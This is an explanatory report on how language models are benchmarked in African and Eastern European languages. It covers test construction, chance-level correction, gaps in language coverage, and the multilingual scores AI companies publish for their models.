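# Measuring how well language models work in African and Eastern European languages

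## How a language model is tested in a language

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can answer questions, translate and draft documents in many languages. Researchers measure how well a model does these things using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the more than 7,000 languages people speak have few benchmarks or none, although AI companies describe their models as multilingual.

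Many African languages, some with millions of speakers, have no tests for language models. In Eastern Europe, the official languages of the European Union have a fair number of tests, but minority languages in the same countries have almost none. The central question is therefore what one can conclude about a model's ability in a language from a test in that language, from tests in other languages, or without any test. The answer depends on how the tests produce their scores.

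### From an English question to a Hausa score

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) translates three English-language tests into African languages, including Hausa, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. One of the tests, AfriMMLU, is based on MMLU, an exam that students in the United States compiled from free online sources. Each question has four options, one of which is correct.

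The researchers kept only five of MMLU's many subjects: high-school geography, microeconomics, elementary mathematics, international law and "global facts". They judged these culturally neutral and easier to translate, since African schools teach many of the technical subjects only in English or French. For Hausa, a language coordinator then hired professional translators to translate each question and its four options. The coordinator reviewed the translations and had weak ones corrected before anyone was paid.

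The Hausa question then goes into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt opens with an English instruction to answer a multiple-choice question on a given subject, and the labels "Question" and "Answer" are also in English. Only the question and the options are in Hausa. A Hausa speaker using a chatbot would more likely write everything in Hausa, so the test differs a little from ordinary use.

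The researchers read a model's answer differently depending on whether the model is open or closed. With an open model, which anyone can download and inspect, software takes the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability, so there is always an answer to score. Companies that sell access to closed models do not usually reveal these probabilities, so the researchers had those models write a reply and used a set of matching rules, called a verbalizer, to turn it into one of the four letters. A rambling or badly formatted reply can therefore be marked wrong even if the model chose the right option.

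The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 336 of the 500 Hausa questions correctly, a score of 67.2%, and scored 87.4% on the same questions in English. The language gap is a model's score in English minus its score in another language on the same test, which here is 20.2 percentage points. These numbers illustrate the method but are a poor guide to what current models can do in Hausa, because several generations of models have followed GPT-4o.

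The scores are also somewhat generous, because Adelani and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt and reported each model's score with its best one. Across the African languages, GPT-4o scored 60.0% with its best wording and 54.8% on average over all five. That is a large difference to come from the wording of an English prompt, which has nothing to do with the language being tested.

### Chance level

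A model that guesses at random gets about 25% of four-option questions right. Leaving this chance level in the score makes weak results look better than they are. Suppose a model scores 40% in some language and 85% in English, so that its raw score in that language is roughly half its English score. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by the remaining 75 points gives (40 − 25)/75 = 20% and (85 − 25)/75 = 80%, so the corrected score is only a quarter of the English one.

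Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a project to build training text for more than 1,000 languages, apply this correction to every test they use. In general form it is

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

with any score below chance set to zero. The logic is easiest to see on the Hausa result. A model that knew 281 of the 500 answers and guessed at the other 219 would get about 55 of the guesses right, for a total of 336. That is GPT-4o's score, and 281 out of 500 is 56%.

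A model that can rule out two absurd options will beat chance without knowing the answer, and the correction for guessing then credits it with knowledge it lacks. Test writers can limit this. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, a reading test in 122 language variants, trained a crude statistical model that saw only which words occurred in their English questions. It scored 28%, against 25% for random guessing, so matching words barely helps on those questions. They also note that models that write out their answers can score below 25%, because an unusable reply counts as wrong.

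The correction matters most when someone compares tests with different chance levels. IrokoBench has two tests besides AfriMMLU. In AfriXNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets a third of the answers right. AfriMGSM consists of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, so guessing gets almost none right. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in percent, before and after correction.

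| Test | Chance level | English | Hausa | Language gap | English, corrected | Hausa, corrected | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | 33.3 | 89.2 | 75.2 | 14.0 | 83.8 | 62.8 | 21.0 |
| AfriMMLU | 25 | 87.4 | 67.2 | 20.2 | 83.2 | 56.3 | 26.9 |
| AfriMGSM | about 0 | 84.0 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 84.0 | 64.8 | 19.2 |

GPT-4o's raw scores in Hausa are lowest in mathematics and highest in sentence inference, which also has the smallest gap. After correction, mathematics has both the highest score and the smallest gap. Adelani and colleagues call AfriMGSM, the mathematics test, the most challenging of the three. The corrected scores still support this for weak models such as Aya-101, but not for GPT-4o.

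A chance-level score can also come from faulty test data. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, GPT-4o scored 32.7% on AfriXNLI, about the one third expected from guessing, but 61.0% on AfriMMLU. A smaller model trained on Lingala text scored exactly one third on AfriXNLI. A fault in AfriXNLI's Lingala data would explain these results better than a weakness in the models.

### Averages

Published results are usually averages across languages, and they depend on how much weight each language gets. Adelani and colleagues weight all languages equally, so Wolof, with 5 million speakers, affects the average as much as Swahili, with at least 71 million. GPT-4o averages 60.0% on AfriMMLU, but its scores range from 33.6% in Ewe to 77.4% in Swahili, so the average is a poor guide to its performance in either language.

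Averaging over tests raises a similar problem. If a language has six reading tests and one knowledge test, a plain average mostly measures reading. Penedo and colleagues therefore correct each test for chance, average within each type of task, and then average across the types. IrokoBench's overall figures are plain averages of three raw scores, each with a different chance level.

### Four abilities in one number

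To answer a geography question correctly in Hausa, a model has to understand the question and know the geography. A wrong answer does not show which it lacked. At least four abilities are worth distinguishing: understanding a language, writing it, knowing facts, and reasoning.

Belebele comes closest to testing comprehension alone. Each question refers to a short passage that contains the answer, and Bandarkar and colleagues avoided questions that require outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. AfriMMLU also tests knowledge, and AfriMGSM also tests reasoning.

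Breaking a score down by subject helps a little to explain it. GPT-4o's lowest Hausa result on AfriMMLU was 56%, in global facts, but it scored only 67% on those questions in English, so much of the difficulty was with the facts themselves. In microeconomics, it scored 98% in English and 70% in Hausa. The model evidently knew the economics but could not apply it when the questions were worded in Hausa, or the translation had made the questions unclear.

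Another way to separate comprehension from knowledge is to machine-translate the Hausa questions back into English and test the model again. The score of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 43.2% to 50.0%, so its Hausa score had understated its knowledge. GPT-4o's score fell from 67.2% to 54.0%, apparently because the translation system handled Hausa less well than GPT-4o did and introduced mistakes into the questions.

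These three tests show very little about the quality of a chatbot's prose when it drafts a letter or explains a diagnosis in Hausa. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing any Hausa, and Adelani and colleagues note that reading answers off probabilities cannot show whether a model writes coherently. In AfriMGSM the model does write out its working, but the scorer checks only the final number.

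### Parallel and native tests

AfriMMLU and Belebele are parallel tests, meaning they contain the same questions in several languages so that scores can be compared. Bandarkar and colleagues, who created Belebele, considered writing new questions in each language but decided against it to keep scores comparable. They chose multiple-choice questions for a similar reason. Tests in which a model marks the answer inside a passage are more sensitive to differences in word structure, which makes them hard to adapt to many languages.

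A parallel test makes the language gap simple to compute. On Belebele, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 87.7% in English and averaged 50.7% in the other language variants, a gap of 37 points.

The drawback of a translated test is that its content stays foreign. Belebele's passages come from English-language news, travel and children's reference sites. The translators had to keep each question aligned with its already translated passage. The researchers accepted that this might add translationese, the unnatural wording that translated text carries over from its source language, because they wanted the questions to be equally difficult in every language.

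A native test, such as an Estonian school exam or a set of questions by Hausa speakers about Hausa proverbs, is written from the start in the language it tests. It can cover what speakers actually talk about, in the way they say it, but it has no matching English version. If a model scores 70% on the Estonian exam, there is no equivalent English score to compare it with, and the 70% depends partly on how hard the exam is. Parallel tests are therefore better for comparing languages, while native tests are better for finding out whether a model is useful to a language's speakers.

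### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Labelled data means examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as sentences tagged as positive or negative. Adelani and colleagues report that Hausa has 77 million speakers and 630 megabytes of web text, or about eight characters per speaker. English has about 19 times as many speakers and 14,000 times as much text.

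Estonian has only about a million speakers, but Estonia's schools, courts and newspapers use it and the European Union publishes its laws in it, so it has a large written presence for its size. Hungarian has roughly 13 million speakers, and the web collection behind the Hausa figure, described in *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta et al., 2023), held about 224 billion characters of Hungarian before cleaning. Even if cleaning had removed nine tenths of that, Hungarian would still have some 35 times as much text as Hausa.

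Speaker numbers are an unreliable measure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, charts them against several measures of data in *Language Data Visualization*, and the chart's notes warn that some sources count only first-language speakers while others include second-language speakers. IrokoBench lists 57 million speakers for Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, while the work that introduced the field's usual ranking of languages lists 22 million.

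That ranking comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues. They found that about 2,500 languages fell into six classes.

| Class | Their name for it | Data available | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
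| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | Dahalo (Kenya) |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Kabyle (Algeria) |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | Zulu, Amharic, Swahili |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | 28 | Ukrainian, Afrikaans |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | Russian, Hungarian |
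| 5 | The Winners | Very much of both | 7 | English, German, French |

Classes 0 to 2, which Joshi and colleagues treat as having limited data or none, hold 98% of the languages they sorted. The scale is coarse, counting a dataset of a thousand examples the same as one of a million, and the placements date from 2020. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, sorted the languages again and found that new resources still went mostly to languages with institutional backing and many speakers. The classes do seem to reflect real differences in resources. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) later found that the typical number of resources on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, jumps from each class to the next, and that at least three quarters of class 0 languages have none there.

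A model's ability in an untested language can't be reliably predicted from the language's place on the scale or the size of its web text. Adelani and colleagues found their lowest scores among the languages with the least text, but within that group the scores did not follow the amount of text. Ewe has 33 megabytes and Lingala 22, and the translators for both worked from the same French version of AfriMMLU. Yet GPT-4o scored 33.6% in Ewe, not far above guessing, and 61.0% in Lingala. It is not clear why.

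## Which languages have tests

The amount of text in a language is a poor predictor of how well a model works in it, so a claim about a model's ability in Ewe or Belarusian needs a test in that language. Nobody keeps a complete register of such tests. Researchers have surveyed papers, model documentation and public datasets, but their totals differ widely because they counted different things.

### Counting papers

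The largest survey is *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It draws on papers posted between 2021 and 2024 in the computational-linguistics section of arXiv, a site for sharing research papers. A language model screened the abstracts, then the team checked the remaining papers by hand and kept 2,024 of them. For each paper, three of the authors recorded the languages, the tasks, the size of the dataset, how its makers had translated it, if at all, and where they worked.

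English appeared most often, nearly 1,000 times, even though the team had excluded English-only benchmarks. Chinese, Spanish, French and German were also near the top. The survey covers 148 countries, counted by where the institutions that made the benchmarks are based, so a Hausa dataset from a German university counts towards Germany. China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States account for at least 40% of the benchmarks.

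The survey leaves out datasets for machine translation and for language identification (naming the language of a text), the two kinds of data that small languages are most likely to have. For example, it excludes FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. It also excludes papers published only in a local journal or at a workshop, which probably affects African and Eastern European languages more than English or Chinese.

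Wu and colleagues also count papers, so a set of Chinese film reviews counts as much as the whole of Belebele. They found that 61.4% of the benchmarks used text originally written in the language and only 13.2% used human translations, whereas *Global PIQA* (2025), which introduces a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, describes nearly all prominent multilingual benchmarks as translations from English. Counting by paper helps to explain the difference, because datasets in one language are numerous and mostly original, while tests that span dozens of languages are mostly translations. A language whose speakers have not built their own datasets usually has only the translations.

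A language with several tests may still have none for a particular use. In about two thirds of the papers, the model only has to choose or label something, and in 23.5% it has to write. News makes up 17% of the material and social media 13.3%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law.

### Counting supported languages

For *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of 20 models and noted which African languages each one supports. They found 41 supported languages and concluded that more than 98% of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages have no support. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had support in every multilingual model for which they could find a list of supported languages.

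"Supported" here means that a model's developers say they included the language. Hussen and colleagues did not test how well any model handles it. They also found no clear list of languages for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, PaLM 2 or DeepSeek, so the count is based on ten smaller models, most several years old. The count is a poor guide to which languages a current chatbot can handle.

The total is uncertain. The preprint, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025), gives 42 languages, but its list includes Oromo twice under different names, which leaves 41. Another table in the preprint lists 38 African languages for NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. Sixteen of those, including Ewe, Lingala, Bemba and Kikuyu, are missing from the combined list. Adding them brings the total to 57, still less than 3% of Africa's languages.

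Hussen and colleagues also report 23 public datasets, but five are collections of plain text for training rather than tests, and at least one, the AG News corpus, is in English. The list does not include Belebele, FLORES-200 or IrokoBench because the team looked at data that the makers of specialised African models had used.

Their review does cover writing systems, which most inventories neglect. Africans use 23 scripts, and the models support three of them (Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez, the script of Amharic and Tigrinya). A test can therefore include a language and still miss many of its readers. Fula, for instance, also has its own script, Adlam, which dates from the 1980s, and a good score on Fula in Latin letters does not show that a model can read it.

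### Counting datasets

*Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sahara, the collection with the widest African coverage. Sahara combines 30 public datasets for 16 tasks and includes 517 languages from 50 of Africa's 54 countries.

However, only 45 of these languages have more than one dataset. The other 472 have data only for language identification. A model can identify a language without understanding it, so Sahara can't show whether a model is useful in those 472 languages. Amharic has the most datasets, with 11, followed by Yoruba with ten and Hausa with nine.

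The number of languages drops quickly as the tasks get closer to what people want from a chatbot:

| Task in Sahara | African languages |
|---|---|
| Identifying the language | 517 |
| Translation | 29 |
| Reading comprehension | 25 |
| General knowledge | 16 |
| Mathematical word problems | 16 |
| Summarising | 10 |
| Answering questions from a passage in free form | 1 |

Sahara takes its reading questions from Belebele and its knowledge and mathematics questions from IrokoBench, so the three can't be counted as separate sources of coverage.

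### Language policy

Adebara and colleagues argue that government policy largely determines which languages have data. Most African states use a European language for official business. Nigeria has 512 indigenous languages and recognises three, at regional level, while Ghana recognises ten of its 73 for institutional use. Schools, newspapers and ministries write mainly in the official language, which leaves little text in other languages for building datasets or training models. Even official status may change little in practice. Swahili is an official language of the African Union, but the Union publishes its website and documents in English and French.

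As evidence, the researchers point out that the 45 languages with several datasets generally have official status or very many speakers. But official languages tend to have more speakers, and the study does not compare official and unofficial languages of similar size. It shows that data and status are linked, but not that policy caused the difference in data.

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 datasets and lists the African languages in each, which allows a rough check of the policy argument. Nigerian Pidgin has no official status, but by the paper's count it has 121 million speakers, more than any other language listed. It fits the argument well, since it appears in seven datasets and none of them tests reading, knowledge or mathematics.

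Official status probably helps a language get tests, but so does having researchers who work on it. Malagasy is an official language of Madagascar and has 25 million speakers, but Ojo and colleagues list it in only three datasets, two for translation and one for sorting sentences by topic. Wolof has 5 million speakers in a region where French has long been the language of government, yet they list it in 12. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, included Wolof in its datasets for recognising names and parts of speech.

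### The main multilingual tests

Six tests provide much of what researchers can currently compare across these regions. Belebele, Global PIQA, AfroBench and FLORES-200 were mentioned earlier. The other two are Global MMLU (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), a translated version of the MMLU exam, and INCLUDE, which consists of exam questions from local sources. In the table, Eastern Europe means the formerly communist countries of Europe, excluding the Caucasus, and Standard Arabic does not count as an African language.

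| Test | Subject | Languages | African languages | Eastern European languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | Exam knowledge | 42 | 9: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Nyanja, Shona, Somali, Swahili, Yoruba | 7: Czech, Lithuanian, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Serbian, Ukrainian |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions | 44 | None | 12: Albanian, Belarusian, Bulgarian, Croatian, Estonian, Hungarian, Lithuanian, Macedonian, Polish, Russian, Serbian, Ukrainian |
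| Belebele | Reading | 122 variants | 29: Afrikaans, Amharic, Bambara, Egyptian Arabic, Fulfulde, Hausa, Igbo, Kabuverdianu, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Luo, Malagasy, Moroccan Arabic, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Oromo, Shona, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Swati, Tigrinya, Tsonga, Tswana, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba, Zulu | 16: Albanian, Bulgarian, Croatian, Czech, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Macedonian, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Serbian, Slovak, Slovene, Ukrainian |
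| FLORES-200 | Translation | About 200 | 57 by AfroBench's count, including Ewe, Fon, Kikuyu and Nuer | The 16 in Belebele, plus Belarusian, Bosnian, Crimean Tatar, Latgalian and Silesian |
| Global PIQA | Everyday knowledge | 141 varieties | Include Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko, Lingala, Malagasy, Urhobo and Zarma | Main results give only a European average |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks | 64 African | 13 in ten or more datasets: Amharic, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba, Zulu; 51 in fewer | None |

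The totals in the third column use different units. Global PIQA has questions written by speakers in 136 varieties of 113 languages, with Brazilian Portuguese, for example, listed separately. AfroBench's 64 entries include Mozambican Portuguese and list Kanuri twice, once in Latin script and once in Arabic. Counting Kanuri once and leaving out Mozambican Portuguese gives 62.

INCLUDE covers many languages, including 12 from Eastern Europe, but none from sub-Saharan Africa, so it can't test models on what Nigerian or Kenyan schools teach. Global MMLU covers both regions, but six of its nine African languages and three of its seven Eastern European ones (Lithuanian, Polish and Serbian) have machine translations that no speaker has corrected.

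### From languages to speakers

AfroBench's 64 entries are about 3% of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Their share of speakers is much larger but hard to estimate.

Ojo and colleagues give speaker numbers for nearly all the languages, including second-language speakers. The numbers add up to about 950 million, leaving out Mozambican Portuguese, the second Kanuri entry and Twi (a form of Akan), and using the lower of two figures for Swahili. Speakers of these languages must make up less than 63% of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people, because the total counts anyone who speaks more than one of them, such as Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, more than once.

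A more cautious estimate includes only large languages whose speakers mostly live in different places. Egyptian, Algerian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic, Somali, Swahili, Zulu and Malagasy together have 474 million speakers, or 32% of Africa's population. So between a third and three fifths of Africans probably speak at least one language in AfroBench.

Many of the languages in AfroBench are tested very little, with 44 appearing in five datasets or fewer. Kikuyu has 8 million speakers, more than Slovak or Croatian, but appears in only two datasets, one for translation and one for sorting sentences by topic. Umbundu, with 7 million speakers, also appears in only one dataset of each kind.

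### Eastern Europe

In Eastern Europe, test coverage of a language depends heavily on whether it is an official language of the European Union, a state language of a country outside it, or a language without a state. The table shows how many languages in each group appear in the four multilingual tests whose language lists are easiest to compare.

| Group | Languages | Global MMLU | INCLUDE | Belebele | FLORES-200 |
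|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official in the EU | 11: Bulgarian, Croatian, Czech, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Romanian, Slovak, Slovene | 4 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| State languages outside the EU | 7: Albanian, Belarusian, Bosnian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian, Ukrainian | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Without a state | 6: Crimean Tatar, Kashubian, Lower Sorbian, Romani, Rusyn, Upper Sorbian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

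EU languages also benefit from projects that cover the Union as a whole. The EU20 suite translates English tests into the Union's languages, and *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) examines the quality of the translations. EuroEval is a public leaderboard that began with the Scandinavian languages and has since added tests in Polish, Czech, Estonian and other languages of the region. For a language such as Polish, the problem is more often that the available tests are translations than that none exist.

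Coverage varies more outside the EU. Ukrainian and Serbian appear in all four tests. Belarusian is missing from Belebele and Global MMLU, and until recently it had few tests besides translation. BelarusianGLUE, published in 2025, adds five tasks in understanding Belarusian, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another. Bosnian appears only in FLORES-200. This is probably less serious than it looks, because Bosnian is so close to Croatian and Serbian that results in those languages should be a good guide to it, whereas Belarusian has no equally close relative among the well-tested languages.

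The languages without a state have almost no tests. Of the six in the table, only Crimean Tatar is in FLORES-200, which also includes Silesian and Latgalian, spoken in Poland and Latvia. A recent addition came from WMT 2025, the yearly conference on machine translation, which held a shared task, a competition in which all teams work on the same data. Teams had to build small models that could both translate and answer questions in Upper Sorbian, Lower Sorbian or Ukrainian. This gave the two Sorbian languages, which have only some tens of thousands of speakers in eastern Germany, a test that Kashubian, Rusyn and Romani still lack.

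Apart from Romani, which has speakers across much of Europe, the languages in this last group are small. In Africa, even languages with several million speakers have about as few tests as Kashubian. A company that adds tests for the ten largest untested languages in each region would therefore reach far more people in Africa than in Eastern Europe.

### Coverage by ability

A language can have a good translation test but no mathematics test, so the next table shows coverage for each ability separately in ten languages. Besides the datasets above, it includes XL-Sum, in which a model summarises news articles, and BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. For Global PIQA, it shows only languages that the paper discusses by name. A dash means that no test in this section is known to cover that ability in that language.

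| Language | Translation | Reading | Knowledge | Mathematics | Free writing | Local culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | FLORES-200 | Belebele | AfriMMLU | AfriMGSM | XL-Sum | BLEnD |
| Amharic | FLORES-200 | Belebele | AfriMMLU | AfriMGSM | XL-Sum | BLEnD |
| Lingala | FLORES-200 | Belebele | AfriMMLU | AfriMGSM | – | Global PIQA |
| Nuer | FLORES-200 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Urhobo | – | – | – | – | – | Global PIQA |
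| Polish | FLORES-200 | Belebele | Global MMLU | Global MMLU (multiple choice) | EuroEval | INCLUDE |
| Ukrainian | FLORES-200 | Belebele | Global MMLU | Global MMLU (multiple choice) | XL-Sum | INCLUDE |
| Belarusian | FLORES-200 | – | INCLUDE | – | – | INCLUDE |
| Crimean Tatar | FLORES-200 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Upper Sorbian | WMT 2025 | WMT 2025 | – | – | – | – |

IrokoBench includes mathematics problems with numerical answers in Hausa and Amharic, while the tests named here for Polish and Ukrainian include only multiple-choice mathematics. Research in the past few years has focused on a small group of African languages, which now have a fairly broad set of tests.

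Free writing is the least well tested skill, even in the languages that have a test for it. All of these tests ask for summaries of existing texts, which are only one kind of writing people want from chatbots. Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 requests to chatbots in each of six languages, including Russian, and found that writing made up 30–45% of them.

Unlike Nuer, the southern Nigerian language Urhobo has questions about daily life written by its own speakers, but no established test of translation or reading. The questions come from Global PIQA, which relied on volunteers, some of whom happened to speak Urhobo. Coverage of the smallest languages often depends on a few people.

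### Why so few languages have tests

Building a test requires people who write the language well, understand the test's purpose and have time to work on it. *Global PIQA* drew on more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries and offered them co-authorship in return. Even so, its official set has only 100 speaker-written questions per language. For Global MMLU, Singh and colleagues asked volunteers to correct machine translations and counted a language as "community translated" once people had translated at least 50 questions. Eleven languages reached that target, including four from Eastern Europe (Czech, Romanian, Russian and Ukrainian) but only one from Africa (Amharic).

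The alternative is to hire professional translators, but the cost limits its use. Singh and colleagues hired translators for Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and took professional translations for ten more languages from a dataset OpenAI had released. Two of those ten, Swahili and Yoruba, are African, and none is Eastern European.

Machine translation saves the least work in the languages that need it most. For the parallel part of *Global PIQA*, speakers corrected machine translations from English. They had to change about 25 characters per question on average across the languages, but 274 in Ekpeye, another language of southern Nigeria, and 209 in Idoma. With that many changes, correcting a translation is hardly quicker than writing a new one. Some questions could not be translated at all. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west, so two questions about directions were dropped.

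Many African languages also have no agreed spelling. Hussen and colleagues point out that this makes even basic text processing difficult. In a test, a scorer that accepts only one spelling will mark a correct answer in another spelling as wrong, so test writers have to decide which spellings to accept before they begin.

Research incentives worsen the shortage of tests for languages with little data. Wu and colleagues describe a cycle in which models do badly in these languages, so researchers turn to languages where they can show progress more easily, and the gap between the two groups widens. A new test on which every model scores near chance is useful to speakers of the language it covers, but it doesn't help rank the leading models.

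Finally, some tests go unused because researchers do not know about them. Ojo and colleagues give this as one reason earlier comparisons had so few African languages. Megaverse, a large multilingual evaluation, tested African languages on only three tasks and used none of the African languages in Belebele. Specialists also overlook available data. Sahara has sentiment data in three African languages, although AfriSenti, a 2023 collection of labelled tweets, covers 14. AfroBench's grid does not mark Malagasy under Belebele, which includes it.

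## What AI companies report

Researchers have built tests for about 60 African languages and for most of the state languages of Eastern Europe, but someone choosing a model mostly sees the few scores that its developer publishes. These scores appear on help pages for programmers and in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Most come from translations of a single exam, MMLU.

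### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI translated MMLU with Azure Translate, Microsoft's machine-translation service, and tested GPT-4 in a range of languages, including Latvian. OpenAI acknowledged that some translations lost details, which could lower scores, and that others kept names in English, which could raise them.

A year later, OpenAI tested fewer languages but took more care. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it worked with outside researchers, including David Adelani of IrokoBench, on a group of tests called Uhura. Two of them, ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions), are translated into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The third, Uhura-Eval, is a native reading test that the researchers created with fluent speakers of Amharic,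 Hausa and Yoruba. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Language | ARC-Easy, GPT-4 | ARC-Easy, GPT-4o | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | Uhura-Eval, GPT-4 | Uhura-Eval, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7 | 94.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 | – | – |
| Swahili | 83.5 | 86.5 | 62.0 | 64.4 | – | – |
| Hausa | 28.8 | 75.4 | 37.6 | 59.2 | 41.9 | 59.4 |
| Amharic | 27.4 | 71.4 | 42.6 | 55.4 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
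| Northern Sotho | 30.0 | 70.0 | 42.9 | 59.1 | – | – |
| Yoruba | 31.7 | 65.8 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 41.9 | 60.5 |

ARC-Easy questions mostly have four options, so GPT-4 did little better than guessing in every African language except Swahili. GPT-4o's improvement on ARC-Easy is far too large to be explained by wording or sampling. The Amharic result on Uhura-Eval is much weaker evidence of progress, because that version has only 77 questions and GPT-4o answered two more correctly than GPT-4.

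OpenAI's summary of these results is less reliable than its tables. The summary gives Hausa's ARC-Easy scores as 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71.4% for GPT-4o, but those are the Amharic scores. Hausa's were 26.1% and 75.4%. OpenAI also wrongly says that GPT-4o narrowed the gap with English in all five languages on both translated tests. On TruthfulQA, the gap widened between those two models from 13.6 to 17.0 points in Swahili and from 25.3 to 30.3 in Yoruba, because the English score rose more.

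OpenAI later hired professional translators to translate MMLU into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and used the translations in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a report by the language-industry news site Slator, gives the number of languages as 13 but lists 14. Slator reports that GPT-5-thinking did slightly better in Swahili and Yoruba than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and that GPT-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, did slightly worse than o3 in every language.

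OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same month for two open models, gives o3's exact scores, which were 90.6% in French, 86.0% in Swahili and 78.0% in Yoruba. The smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 80.2%, 60.7% and 50.1% at its highest reasoning setting, about 10 points behind o3 in French and 28 points behind in Yoruba.

The reasoning setting also affected scores more in the African languages. When OpenAI raised it from low to high for gpt-oss-120b, the French score rose by 5.0 points, the Swahili score by 12.4 and the Yoruba score by 12.7. The score of a company's best model at its highest reasoning setting may be a poor guide to how a cheaper model performs at a faster setting, and the difference is likely to be largest for speakers of low-resource languages.

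### Scores by language in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) has the most detailed results of any recent card. Anthropic tested five models from three companies on Global MMLU, the version of MMLU in 42 languages, and listed scores for the 12 languages it classed as low-resource, nine of which are African. The table shows the scores for those nine with the card's averages for the other languages, and adds an unweighted average of the nine.

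| Language or group | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Swahili | 84.3 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Amharic | 85.7 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Hausa | 78.8 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
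| Malagasy | 80.9 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 88.2 |
| Somali | 78.5 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.9 |
| Shona | 79.5 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| Nyanja (Chichewa) | 75.9 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 88.1 | 85.3 |
| Average of the nine African languages | 79.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Average of all 42 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 90.1 |

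The models' scores span 1.5 points in English but more than 11 in Igbo, so English scores don't show which model is better in Igbo. The overall average can also rise while the score in one language falls. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average rose by 0.8 points, but the Igbo score fell by 1.2.

Anthropic reports results for Eastern European languages only as part of group averages. It counted Russian, Polish and Czech as high-resource and Romanian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Lithuanian as mid-resource. Both groups average at most 3.1 points below English, so scores in these languages are probably high overall. But if Lithuanian scored ten points below the other 13 languages in its group, the group's average would be only 0.7 points lower, and readers could not tell that Lithuanian was behind.

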